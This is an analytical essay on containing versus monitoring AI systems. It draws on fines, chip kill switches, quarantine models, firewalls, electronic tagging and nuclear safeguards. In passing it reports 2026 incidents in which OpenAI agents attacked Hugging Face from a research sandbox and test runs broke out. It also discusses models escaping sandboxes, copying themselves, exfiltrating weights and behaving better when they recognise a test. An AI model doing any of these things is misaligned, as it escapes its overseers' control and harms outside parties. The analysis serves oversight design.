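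A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine under the AI Act of 3% of that, or €600 million. If its managers think there is a 10% chance of being fined the full amount, the expected cost is €60 million. If proper containment costs €100 million, the fine alone won't persuade them to pay for it. They would need to think the chance of the full fine was greater than one in six.

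Even this calculation overstates the fine's incentive for containment, because it assumes that containment removes all risk of being fined. If containment only cut the chance from 10% to 4%, it would save the company €36 million in expected fines. The Commission may also impose much less than the maximum. The penalties in California's suit look smaller still. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 at $2,500 each, though it could count violations differently and reach a far larger total. The court-ordered changes and the loss of profits probably worry OpenAI more than the penalties.

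Companies also have reasons besides fines to avoid incidents, since they can lose customers or have to pause research, as OpenAI did. But fines can matter even to a very rich company. etailment reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and that in September Google stopped favouring its own services in search results. The fine may not have been the only reason for the change.

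Third-party monitoring can make a fine more effective by making it more likely. If an outside monitor raised the chance of the €600 million fine from 10% to 50%, the expected cost would rise from €60 million to €300 million, and containment at €100 million would become cheaper than risking the fine. The monitor wouldn't need power to stop the model, but its evidence would have to reach a regulator. Most of the 2026 assessors report to the developer, which weakens this effect.

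Fines can also discourage a company from looking for its own failures. A developer that expects a fine for everything it finds in old transcripts might prefer not to search them. A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than promptly reported incidents. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but these help only if the regulator can detect such answers.

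### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company takes too little care if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an escaped model could do €10 billion of damage, and spending €30 million on better containment would cut the chance of an escape from 2% to 1%. The expected damage falls by €100 million, so the spending is worthwhile for society.

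But if the developer has only €1 billion, that is the most it can lose. The better sandbox reduces its expected loss by only €10 million, so the developer keeps its €30 million. It can make this choice even if it takes the law seriously and judges the risk correctly, because most of the loss would fall on somebody else. Liability insurance doesn't automatically solve this, because a company has little reason to buy cover for damage it could never have paid for.

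A cap on fines has a similar effect on a company that could pay more. The developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces the same €600 million maximum whether its model causes €1 billion of damage or €100 billion. Victims might sue for the rest, but they would have to trace the harm to the developer, and its assets would limit what they could recover. It therefore makes sense to require containment in advance for a system that could do more damage than its developer can pay for.

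### Deterring the company and stopping the system

The threat of a fine, if it affects safeguards at all, does so while managers are deciding how much to spend on them. By the time a model attacks someone, they have already made that decision, and the model has no money to lose. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in hours, while the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days just to answer its preliminary findings. A fine for that attack comes too late to stop it or deter the choices that led to it, though it might affect how the company runs its next test.

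The implementing regulation lets the Commission define how a developer shares information with it in real or near real time, which could help it detect an attack sooner and act faster. But the Commission would need people ready to read the information at any hour. If they saw an attack, they would still have to get the developer to stop the model, or obtain an order and wait for the developer to obey it.

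### Enforcement through computing hardware

Some proposals would make stopping faster by controlling the chips that AI models need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals for international agreements on advanced AI. Some include a kill switch that turns chips off. Others would have the chip's built-in software require a licence, and the chip would stop working normally when the licence expired. Under the strictest arrangements, all the important chips would be kept in monitored buildings with inspectors, and the operator could cut the power to a whole building from one point.

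Controls on supply would also track new chips from the factory to an approved data centre. Tracking is feasible for now because so few companies make the chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, ASML is the only maker of a type of machine needed to produce them, and three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. Governments could halt production if they had to, but that would limit the models developers could build later. The company in the two-month case already has its chips, so stopping deliveries wouldn't interrupt its model.

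A kill switch could work within minutes, but refusing to renew a one-month licence could take up to a month to have any effect. A shorter licence would reduce that delay, though a fault in the licensing system would then interrupt legitimate work more often. Whoever controlled the kill switch would become an obvious target for attackers, because one break-in could shut down many companies at once.

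Authorities also can't switch off chips they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, partly because of its cooling equipment. A data centre a tenth that size looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The estimate of 10,000 comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Of the 20.2 million AI chips they count worldwide, 15.7 million can be linked to an owner through public information, and they think roughly a million might remain unaccounted for after a closer search.

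These limits matter more for an escaped or stolen model than for one still on its developer's machines. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a thief could run a copy somewhere too small for a satellite to detect. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own research environment. Cutting the power there would have stopped them from issuing new commands, although any code they had left on Hugging Face's servers might have kept running.

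Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would operate the controls, what would trigger a response, and what should follow a detected violation. They also set aside legal and commercial obstacles. The trigger matters because OpenAI could have stopped its own tests after the June 27 alert without special chips, but it let them continue. An outside body with a kill switch would have done better only if it had seen the same alert and taken it more seriously.

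## Quarantine, network security and prison: direct comparisons

The AI incidents of 2026 show how containment and monitoring can each fail, but not how the same system would have fared under the other arrangement. In older fields, researchers have made that comparison. Epidemiologists have compared quarantine with watching people for symptoms, information security researchers have compared firewalls with intrusion detection, and two economists have compared prison with electronic tags.

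In these studies, the monitor generally works for the health authority, firm or prison service that could have imposed the restriction. The studies are therefore evidence about how well monitoring works, but not about whether outsiders should trust a developer.

### Quarantine and symptom monitoring

During an Ebola epidemic, officials in New Jersey put a nurse returning from West Africa in a quarantine tent, then released the nurse for symptom monitoring at home in Maine. Corey Peak, an epidemiologist, told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that the episode made him and his colleagues notice how little evidence there was for choosing between quarantine and symptom monitoring.

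*Comparing nonpharmaceutical interventions for containing emerging epidemics* (Peak, Childs and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model of seven diseases to compare quarantine with active monitoring. Both policies apply to people who may have caught a disease but feel well. Quarantine separates them from others. Under active monitoring, they carry on with their lives while somebody checks them regularly, perhaps twice a day, and isolates anyone who develops symptoms.

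*Comparative Impact of Individual Quarantine vs. Active Monitoring of Contacts* (Peak, Kahn and colleagues, 2020) summarises the earlier work, which found that quarantine did more than monitoring against influenza, which runs its course quickly, and hepatitis A, which people can pass on for a long time before they feel ill. Quarantine added little beyond monitoring against SARS and MERS, because people with those diseases usually develop distinctive symptoms at about the time they become infectious.

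The reason becomes clear if we follow one infected person:

1. The person catches the disease. Some days later they become infectious, and some days later they develop symptoms. Either can happen first.
2. Once a health worker notices the symptoms, the person goes into isolation under either policy. From then on the two policies work equally well.
3. Until then, someone under monitoring meets other people as usual, while someone in quarantine meets very few.
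4. Quarantine can therefore do better only by preventing infections between the start of infectiousness and the start of isolation. If symptoms come first and the checks are frequent, that period hardly exists. If infectiousness comes two days before symptoms, even a perfect check for symptoms is two days late.

Suppose an infected person would pass the disease to two others if nobody intervened. Suppose also that quarantine prevents 75% of the infections that would happen before symptoms, and isolation prevents 90% of those that would happen afterwards. If 40% of infections would happen before symptoms, monitoring people and isolating them once symptoms appear leaves an average of 0.92 new infections, while quarantine leaves 0.32. If only 5% would happen before symptoms, the averages are 0.29 and 0.22, so quarantine is hardly worth imposing.

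Harm that spreads before it is visible is a problem for any kind of monitoring. Unlike a delay caused by a lazy monitor, the delay in detecting such harm doesn't get shorter if the monitor works harder, because at first there is nothing to see.

### The COVID-19 estimates

In early 2020 nobody knew how much COVID-19 spread before symptoms, so Peak and colleagues ran the model in their preprint with two published estimates of the serial interval, the time between one person falling ill and the person they infect falling ill. In both versions, people developed symptoms an average of 5.2 days after infection. A serial interval shorter than that suggests people often infect others before they feel ill.

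The measure of success in the model is the effective reproductive number, the average number of people each case infects while a policy is in force. An outbreak shrinks if this number is below one. With no policy, the number averaged 2.2. The table gives median results when health workers trace 90% of contacts, take half a day on average to reach them, and check them twice a day.

| | Serial interval of 4.8 days | Serial interval of 7.5 days |
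|---|---|---|
| Average start of infectiousness | 0.77 days before symptoms | 0.51 days after symptoms |
| Share of infections before symptoms | 20.5% | 0.065% |
| Reproductive number under quarantine | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Reproductive number under monitoring | 1.55 | 0.54 |

The start of infectiousness differs by only 1.3 days between the columns, but that was enough to change monitoring from nearly as good as quarantine to a policy that let the outbreak grow. With the shorter interval, only quarantine brought the reproduction number below one in 84% of simulations, either policy was enough in 12%, and neither was in 4%.

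How well people carried out the policy mattered as much as which policy they chose. In a second setting, health workers traced only half the contacts, took two days to reach them, and confined them badly. Usually, neither policy stopped the outbreak. With the shorter interval, quarantine cut the reproductive number by 17% and monitoring by 3%. A 17% cut from 2.2 leaves about 1.8, so badly run quarantine did worse than well-run monitoring, even though the shorter interval favoured quarantine.

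Quarantine also confines many people who aren't infected. If p is the share of traced contacts who have the disease, the number of people to quarantine to prevent one infection that monitoring would have missed is:

1 ÷ (p × (reproductive number under monitoring − reproductive number under quarantine))

With the longer interval, the median difference was 0.043, so officials would need to quarantine 23 infected people to prevent one extra infection. If 5% of contacts were infected, they would need to quarantine 468 people. In Taiwan's SARS outbreak, only 24 of the 55,632 people in quarantine turned out to have the disease. At that rate, officials would need to quarantine almost 54,000 people with the longer interval and nearly 2,500 with the shorter one, which is still a lot of people to quarantine for two weeks.

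People may also avoid a policy they dislike. Peak and colleagues warn that patients may hesitate to name their friends, or contacts may dodge the tracers, if the result is quarantine. With the longer interval, this could cancel or reverse quarantine's advantage. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that if each contact the tracers miss infects 2.2 people, quarantine loses its whole advantage when tracing falls from 90% of contacts to about 87%.

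These results all come from simulations, so they depend on assumptions about the disease. A National Academies synthesis of quarantine models, including the 2017 one, found that the general conclusions were unlikely to depend heavily on one pathogen, population or modelling approach. This supports the reasoning, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than data from a real outbreak in which officials tried both policies.

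An AI model may behave better if it recognises a test, whereas a virus doesn't suppress its symptoms because somebody is checking. Two checks a day are frequent for a disease that takes five days to cause symptoms, but they would be too infrequent for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Epidemiologists can call a reproductive number of 0.57 a success, although people go on infecting each other for a while. That standard would be far too lax for a model that could do grave harm the first time it got out.

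Break-ins among the test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July were about a tenth as common as infections in Taiwan's quarantine. But cutting a test run off from the internet is a much smaller burden than confining a person for two weeks, so restricting thousands of harmless runs to stop one bad one could still make sense.

### Firewalls and intrusion detection

A firewall blocks traffic, whereas an intrusion detection system only raises an alarm about suspicious activity on the network, and a person then decides whether to investigate. *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Cavusoglu, 2009) analyses how each tool affects the value of the other. An earlier working paper, *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007), sets out the mathematics of the model, which is theoretical and uses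 no data from real firms.

The model is a game between a firm and the users of its network. The firm chooses its tools and how sensitive to make them. Users then decide whether to hack the system while the firm decides whom to investigate. A hacker gains µ from an undetected intrusion but incurs a penalty β if caught. An investigation costs the firm c and always reveals an intrusion if there was one, in which case the firm avoids or recovers a share φ of the damage d.

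Without a detection system, the firm has to investigate users at random. If it investigated everyone, nobody would hack and the investigations would be a waste of money. If it investigated nobody, everyone would hack. The game settles where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

- A user is indifferent about hacking when the gain equals the expected penalty, so the firm investigates a share µ/β of users.
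- The firm is indifferent about investigating when the cost equals the damage it expects to save, so a share c/(φd) of users hack.

The working paper gives an example with µ = 8, β = 10, c = 2, d = 100 and φ = 0.5. The firm investigates 80% of users, and 4% of all users hack.

A detection system lets the firm concentrate on users who set off alarms. If the system is sensitive enough, investigating alarms is enough to deter hackers. If it isn't, the firm can be worse off than with no detection system. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for the example's values, with normal use by an employee worth 50 to the firm.

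| | No detection system | Catches 80% of intrusions, with alarms for 64% of innocent users | Catches 60% of intrusions, with alarms for 36% of innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the firm investigates | 80% of users | Everyone who sets off an alarm | Everyone who sets off an alarm, and half of the rest |
| Users who hack | 4% | 3.2% | 6.25% |
| Average payoff to the firm per employee | 44 | 45.2 | 41.8 |

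The error rates are unrealistically high, but they show how a weak monitor can backfire. With the less sensitive setting, a hacker has a 40% chance of not setting off an alarm, so investigating the alarms isn't enough to deter hacking. The firm must also investigate some users who don't set off alarms. But these users look more innocent than before, so the firm will pay to investigate them only if hacking is more common. Hacking therefore rises until these investigations are worthwhile again.

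Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu distinguish two effects of a detection system. It helps the firm target its investigations, which is always a benefit, and it changes how often people hack, which can help or hurt. When the system is weak, the harm from the second effect outweighs the benefit of the first. In the example, the best setting catches exactly 80% of intrusions. A lower setting doesn't deter enough hacking, and a higher one produces more false alarms with no compensating benefit.

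### When a second tool helps

The firewall applies only to outsiders, such as suppliers and business partners, and blocks some legitimate ones. Its effect on the detection system depends largely on how the firm would handle outsiders without a firewall.

Without a firewall, some firms would shut out all outsiders because the expected damage from admitting them exceeds the benefit. A firewall lets such a firm admit a selected group. The detection system then becomes more valuable because it has more people to watch. The two tools can therefore be what economists call complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

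Other firms would let outsiders in anyway. For them, a firewall keeps out some of the people the detection system would otherwise have watched. Having both tools can still be better than having one, but they are substitutes, so the second adds less than it would alone.

The tools can also conflict, so that the firm would do better with only one of them. This always happens when the detection system is too weak to deter hackers, but it can happen even when each tool is useful alone. In the same example, suppose that only one outsider in ten is legitimate and that the firm has left its firewall on a strict setting, which stops 86% of illegitimate outsiders but also 60% of legitimate ones.

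With neither tool, an outsider who seeks access is worth 0.80 to the firm on average. The firewall alone raises that to 1.25. The detection system alone, at its best setting, raises it to 1.61. If the firm then adds the strict firewall, the value drops to 1.39, because the firewall turns away useful customers to prevent hacking that the detection system already discourages.

Choosing the right settings removes the conflict. In the working paper's example, the best firewall without a detection system stops 54.8% of illegitimate outsiders and 13.4% of legitimate ones. With a detection system, the firm should loosen the firewall so that it stops 49.4% and 9.5% of these groups, respectively. The detection system's best setting is the same with or without a firewall. Hackers face no penalty when a firewall turns them away, so the firewall doesn't change whether those who get in decide to hack.

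Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu tried two variations, one in which legitimate users never want to hack and one in which outsiders face a smaller penalty than employees. The pattern of results stayed the same. They acknowledge, however, that a detection system may be worth less in practice if the firm can't enforce penalties. The game also happens only once, so hackers don't learn from earlier rounds or move on to easier targets.

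The biggest difference between network security and AI containment is network security's dependence on penalties. The firm can loosen its firewall mainly because monitoring makes people hack less. A developer can't count on monitoring to deter an AI model, so it has less reason to loosen a sandbox when monitoring is in place. Monitoring could still help by allowing a faster response, but only if the developer can undo much of the damage. If φ is close to zero, as it would be for an irreversible catastrophe, an investigation costs more than it saves.

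### Prison and electronic tagging

From late 1997, judges in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires could send people awaiting trial home with an electronic ankle tag instead of keeping them in prison. A receiver in the house picked up the tag's signal, and a private company investigated if the signal stopped or someone tampered with the tag. Where necessary, the company told the prison service, which sent a patrol.

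Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013), in *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, asked whether people who had worn an electronic tag were less likely to return to detention for a new crime than people who had been in prison. A simple comparison of the two groups could be misleading because judges might tag the people they consider safest, who would reoffend less even if tagging had no effect.

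The way the province's courts assigned judges made it possible to avoid this problem. Each arrested person went to the judge on duty that day in that district, and a lottery decided which judges were on duty. Of 293 judges, 193 never used tagging, and the other 100 used it for 2.68% of the people who came before them, so whether somebody got a tag depended partly on the lottery.

Suppose one judge tags 10% of defendants and another tags none. The lottery gives them similar defendants. If the first judge's defendants have a reoffending rate 1.5 percentage points lower, and tagging is the only reason, then the tagged tenth account for the whole difference, and tagging must have cut their reoffending rate by 15 percentage points. Di Tella and Schargrodsky applied this reasoning across all the judges with at least ten cases. For each defendant, they measured the judge's tendency to use tagging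 by the share of that judge's other defendants who were tagged.

The method works only if the lottery produced similar groups and the judges' views affected reoffending only through tagging. The groups look alike, since about 26.5% of defendants had been in prison before and 5.5% faced a murder charge, whether or not their judge favoured tagging. Lenient judges might have granted bail more often, which would have kept some minor offenders out of the data. But minor charges made up 8% of lenient judges' cases and 9% of strict judges' cases, so bail probably didn't distort the results much.

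The researchers compared 386 men who had worn electronic tags with 1,140 similar men who had been in prison. Over an average of 2.85 years after release, 22.37% of the men from prison returned to detention for a new crime, compared with 13.21% of the tagged men. Estimates based on the lottery that assigned cases to judges put the reduction from tagging at 11 to 16 percentage points, which is about half the prison group's rate or more.

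The 16-point effect is large, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error running from roughly 2 to 30 points. The study also counts only men whom the police caught in the same province.

### Absconding and crimes during the sentence

The result above is mostly about what people did after their release. A different advantage of prison is that people can't easily commit crimes against the public while they are inside.

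Of the 386 men with tags, 66 (17%) broke them and fled. The prison group had no recorded escapes. The police later caught 18 of the 66 for new crimes, and nobody knows how many crimes the other 48 committed. Di Tella and Schargrodsky include the 18 who were caught in the reoffending rate for tagging, so the comparison with prison already counts some crimes that prison would have prevented. Without the men who fled, the rate falls to about 10% (33 of 320).

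One man wearing an electronic tag fled and killed a family of four, including two children. He had been charged only with illegally possessing a handgun, but he had an earlier conviction for a triple murder. The province suspended the programme in 2008. A previous prison term was one of the few things that predicted both escape and reoffending, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky suggest that a reasonable rule would have excluded people with criminal records.

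They also estimated the costs and benefits, assuming that every man who fled went on committing crimes for the rest of his intended detention:

- The province saved $15,840 per person because a tag cost about $24 a day less than prison, over an average of 660 days.
- Less reoffending after release saved victims $8,056.
- Crimes by men who had fled cost victims $5,436.

The net benefit was $18,460 for each person tagged, but it would be only $2,620 without the savings from cheaper detention.

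The calculation values an average crime at $340, a figure extrapolated from victims' material losses in robberies. That might be reasonable for a typical theft, but not for the murder of a family. The net benefit across all 386 men is about $7.1 million, so a single very rare escape with social costs above that would cancel the gains from the entire group, even if the average outcome looked good.

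### Evidence on tagging from other countries

Sweden let prisoners apply to leave prison early and wear a tag, provided they had an occupation and accepted regular sobriety checks. Di Tella and Schargrodsky describe an evaluation by Fredrik Marklund and Stina Holmberg (2009), which found less reoffending among those who took part. But the participants were 38 years old on average and less likely to have earlier convictions than comparable prisoners. They had also chosen to apply, and the tag came with other conditions, so this result is weaker evidence that the tag itself reduced reoffending.

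American studies were less encouraging. Renzema and Mayo-Wilson concluded in a 2005 review that the existing data didn't support tagging as a way to reduce crime. But some of the studies didn't compare tagging with prison. In Georgia, for example, researchers found no difference in reoffending between violent offenders released with tags and those released without them. That shows little about replacing prison with tagging, since neither group would have been in prison anyway.

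Prison conditions in Buenos Aires may also have made tagging look unusually good. The prisons were violent and well over 30% above capacity, and an official report called them "schools of criminals". A well-run prison might do less damage, so tagging would have a smaller advantage over it.

The reduction in reoffending has no clear equivalent for an AI system. People change during two years in prison, and most are eventually released. A model's weights don't change in a sandbox unless somebody trains it, and its developer can decide never to release it. The escapes are more relevant, but the police have only one person to arrest when a prisoner flees, whereas an escaped model might copy itself.

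### What the comparisons have in common

Monitoring did best in these studies when a warning came early enough for someone to prevent the harm. Fever is a useful warning for SARS because it appears at about the time a patient becomes dangerous to others. A broken ankle tag is more ambiguous because it shows that someone has fled but not what he will do next, and the patrol has to find him before his next crime. A crude monitor that gives an earlier warning can therefore be more useful than a very sensitive one.

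Each safeguard also raised or lowered the value of others. Loosening the firewall made sense once a detection system was deterring hackers. In the COVID-19 model, social distancing complemented contact tracing by reducing infections from people the tracers had missed. With distancing already in place and half of contacts traced, monitoring cut the reproductive number by a further 15% and quarantine by 32%. In Buenos Aires, 20% of the men tagged after time in prison fled, compared with 13% of those tagged without going to prison first. Time in prison may have made the men more likely to flee, though the two groups could have differed in other ways.

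Restriction had side effects that are easy to miss when checking only whether the barrier holds. An exposed person who fears quarantine may avoid contact tracers, and a strict firewall loses legitimate business even when no one reports an intrusion. The Argentine study would have reached a very different conclusion if it had counted only escapes, of which it recorded 66 under tagging and none from prison.

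## Nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories: using both

Nuclear sites use both barriers and alarms. A thief has all night to cut through a fence if no alarm alerts the guards, and guards responding to an alarm may arrive too late if no fence has slowed the thief down. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, worked out how barriers, alarms and guards depend on each other. Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked there, set out the approach in a textbook, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*.

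### Alarms that come in time

An alarm lets guards stop an intruder only if the remaining barriers take longer to cross than the guards take to arrive. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) calls this the principle of timely detection. If the guards need four minutes, an alarm on the outer fence, with ten minutes of walls and doors still to cross, gives them enough time, but an alarm on the vault door, with one minute left, is too late however reliable it is. The critical detection point is the last sensor that still leaves the guards enough time.

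Strong barriers don't help the guards if an intruder meets them before triggering the first alarm, because nobody is on the way yet. Garcia says in an interview with Purvis (2013), *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that "delay without detection is not effective". If the police take 20 minutes to reach a shop, the owner needs barriers that delay a burglar for more than 20 minutes after the alarm. Few shops have them, so Garcia suggests not leaving money in the till overnight.

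Sandia's method for calculating the odds is the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI. Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, gives the mathematics. For each sensor along the intruder's route:

- D is the probability that the sensor detects the intruder.
- C is the probability that the message reaches the guards.
- A = D × C is the probability of an alarm that the guards hear about.
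- R is the probability that the guards then arrive before the intruder finishes.

Numbering the sensors in the order the intruder meets them, the probability of interruption is:

P(I) = R₁A₁ + (1 − A₁)R₂A₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)R₃A₃ + …

Each term covers the case in which every earlier alarm failed and this one got through.

Suppose a first sensor detects the intruder with probability 0.5, early enough for the guards to arrive, and a second detects with probability 0.9, but too late. Each alarm reaches the guards with probability 0.95. The first term is 1 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the second is zero because R₂ is zero, so the guards interrupt the intruder with probability 0.475. They hear at least one alarm about 92% of the time, so a manager who counted alarms would overestimate the chance of interruption by a factor of almost two.

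Sasser analyzes a hypothetical plant where the intruder cuts a fence, crosses open ground past a camera, forces an outer door, goes down a hallway and forces an inner door. The camera detects 30% of intruders. The sensor on the outer door detects 97%, but leaves the guards 3.6 minutes to respond, and they need four on average. Times vary a little, so the guards still have about a 13% chance of arriving in time. The table shows how the probability of interruption changes if the plant improves one thing at a time.

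| Change to the plant | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.352 |
| The camera catches 80% of intruders | 0.751 |
| The guards arrive in three minutes | About 0.88 |
| The hallway takes 2 to 2.5 minutes to cross, up from half a minute | Close to 0.9 |

Getting the guards there a minute sooner helps more than a better camera, because it makes an excellent sensor useful even if it previously went off slightly too late. Sasser suggests slowing the intruder with a hallway barrier that drops when the outer door's alarm goes off, so the monitor triggers more containment.

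An exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) has a similar result. At another hypothetical site, cutting the response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises the probability of interruption from 0.54 to 0.88. Adding barriers around the target that delay an intruder by two more minutes raises it to 0.99. Then adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence makes no visible difference.

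### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that messages from different sensors fail independently, which is wrong if they all use the same radio. Suppose two sensors each detect 90% of intruders in time, and each message has a 95% chance of getting through. If the messages fail independently, the guards miss about 2% of intruders. If both sensors share a radio, so that one fault blocks both messages, the guards miss about 6%. This is a common-cause failure, and a third sensor on the same radio would hardly help.

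Someone also has to decide what the alarm means. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, treats this as part of detection. Its 2025 *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* defines the probability of detection as the probability that a sensor picks up the act multiplied by the probability that someone assesses the alarm correctly. OpenAI's June 27 alert failed at the second step, when the on-call staff judged that the run could continue.

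People are not very good at this kind of watching. Garcia told Purvis that, according to research, a person can watch up to four monitors for about 20 minutes before becoming less effective. She thinks security cameras are mostly useful for the footage they provide after the event, which helps if the owner can tolerate losing the asset. If the loss would be intolerable, she says, the system has already failed by the time an attacker is about to get the asset.

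After interrupting an intruder, guards still have to neutralise them. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a Sandia National Laboratories training course, defines this as capturing or killing the intruder or making them flee. If the guards in the first example won 80% of their fights, the site would stop only 38% of intruders. The course multiplies the chances of interruption and neutralisation in this way for teaching, but its slides call the method "now-discredited" and say that analysts would normally simulate the whole attack. The course also judges a site by its most vulnerable route, so strengthening the other routes doesn't improve its rating.

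### How long a sandbox has to last

Under Sandia's rule, the sandbox in the two-month case only has to hold from when the model first does something the monitor would recognise until the model is shut down. With a daily log reading and a two-hour shutdown, that is 26 hours. With a live alert and a ten-minute shutdown, a much weaker sandbox might be enough.

Nobody knows how to rate a sandbox by the hours it would delay a model. A fence takes about as long to cut one day as the next, and the IAEA guidance includes an example plan for testing how long a fence delays people. A model might need three days to find a flaw in its sandbox and then a second to use it. Any other copy that learned of the flaw could get out at once, whereas a second burglar would still have to cut through the next fence. A newer model might find the same flaw in an hour. If engineers changed the software every few days,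 the company also couldn't learn much about the sandbox in week six from a test in week one.

The rule works better for the theft of a model's weights, because large files take time to move. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the network lets out at most 100 megabits per second. Copying them out would take about 22 hours, so an alarm that went off near the start would leave most of a day to cut the connection. Someone who checked the logs only each morning could still discover the theft too late. A bandwidth limit would also do little to stop a model from attacking other people's computers, because an attack may require very little data.

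The deadline for intervening also differs. Sandia's course counts a nuclear thief's journey out of the site as part of the route, so guards can still stop someone who has already reached the material. Stopping the original AI model doesn't recover a copy that is already running elsewhere.

### Inspecting the state that runs the site

Guards at a nuclear site protect its material from thieves. They generally can't protect anyone from the government that runs or licenses the site, and the IAEA's guidance makes nuclear security a national responsibility. International inspectors check whether a state has taken material from its own plants and lied about it. Their position is closer to that of an outside assessor who distrusts an AI developer.

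Their work starts with accounts. The state declares how much nuclear material each plant has, and inspectors check whether the books agree with what is there:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for. It could be stuck in the pipes, somebody could have taken it, or the measurement could be wrong.

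Accounts become much less useful at a large plant. If a plant processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 0.5%, the uncertainty is 25 kg, which is enough for several bombs. Remeasuring everything at each visit would also take far too long.

The IAEA therefore adds seals and cameras. An inspector measures a container once and seals it, and on the next visit can check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. Cameras record whether anyone moved the container in the meantime. If a seal is broken or a camera has stopped working, the inspector may have to measure again. (The IAEA groups these methods under "containment and surveillance", but a seal is really a monitoring device. Anybody with pliers can break one. They just can't easily hide that they did.)

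The IAEA had a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals. That is roughly 100 seals per inspector, which is more manageable than measuring all the material again. However, the agency says its funding for safeguards has not kept pace with demand.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA bases its inspections on two standards. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that such an amount is missing. The table gives the main values.

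| Material | Significant quantity | Standard timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals are shorter for material that is closer to being usable in a weapon. Spent fuel needs chemical processing before anyone can use its plutonium. This processing is a barrier in Sandia's sense because it takes time after the material is gone.

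But some of the detection goals are too slow by Sandia's rule. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into a weapon component in about seven to ten days, but aims to detect the loss within a month. A state that took the metal just after an inspection could have the component before anyone noticed. The threat of discovery might still deter the state, and a component isn't a usable arsenal, but inspectors couldn't count on interrupting the work.

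Inspectors also have no one they can send to stop a violation. If they find one, they report it to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The board can call on the state to correct the violation and can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran hadn't declared. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. A penalty this slow, like a fine on an AI developer, can't stop an act already under way.

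The inspectors' conclusions also cover only what they had the right to inspect. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that safeguarded material at selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use, or had left safeguards as the states' agreements allowed. The inspectors don't see those states' weapons programmes, much as an assessor at OpenAI may see one model's training and not another's.

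### Why counting doesn't work for software

Nuclear accounting works because taking plutonium leaves less of it behind. If somebody copies a model's weights, the original is still there and the accounts still balance. An inspector would have to track every copy, or watch the chips and network connections that a copy would need.

There is also no agreed AI equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium. A large model with poor tools might be less dangerous than a smaller one that has learned to hack, and new software around a model can make it more capable without changing its weights. An inspectorate could set a threshold based on computing power or test scores, but would probably have to revise it far more often than the IAEA revises its own, because the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

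Seals are also harder to use on an AI sandbox than on a plutonium container, where a broken seal is unusual and worth investigating. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the sandbox's settings and check on the next visit whether they had changed. But an AI developer might change its sandbox every week for ordinary reasons, so the fingerprint would nearly always be different, and the inspector would have to work out whether each change mattered. A seal might still suit the two-month case if the company agreed to freeze the few settings that control internet access.

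### The drains at Pirbright

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are in some ways a closer parallel, because germs copy themselves. On August 3, 2007, British authorities confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious disease of livestock, on a farm in Surrey. The farm was a few miles from Pirbright, where the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health studied the virus and a private company, Merial, used it to make vaccines.

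Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated the outbreak and announced its results in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). Live virus of the strain involved could get into the laboratory site's drains. The regulator judged it likely that contaminated waste water had then leaked into the soil, according to VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007). Christian Today's *Report says foot and mouth blamed on 'shabby' lab* (2008) reports that a tree root had damaged a pipe. Livestock on eight farms caught the disease in August and September, and the authorities culled thousands of animals.

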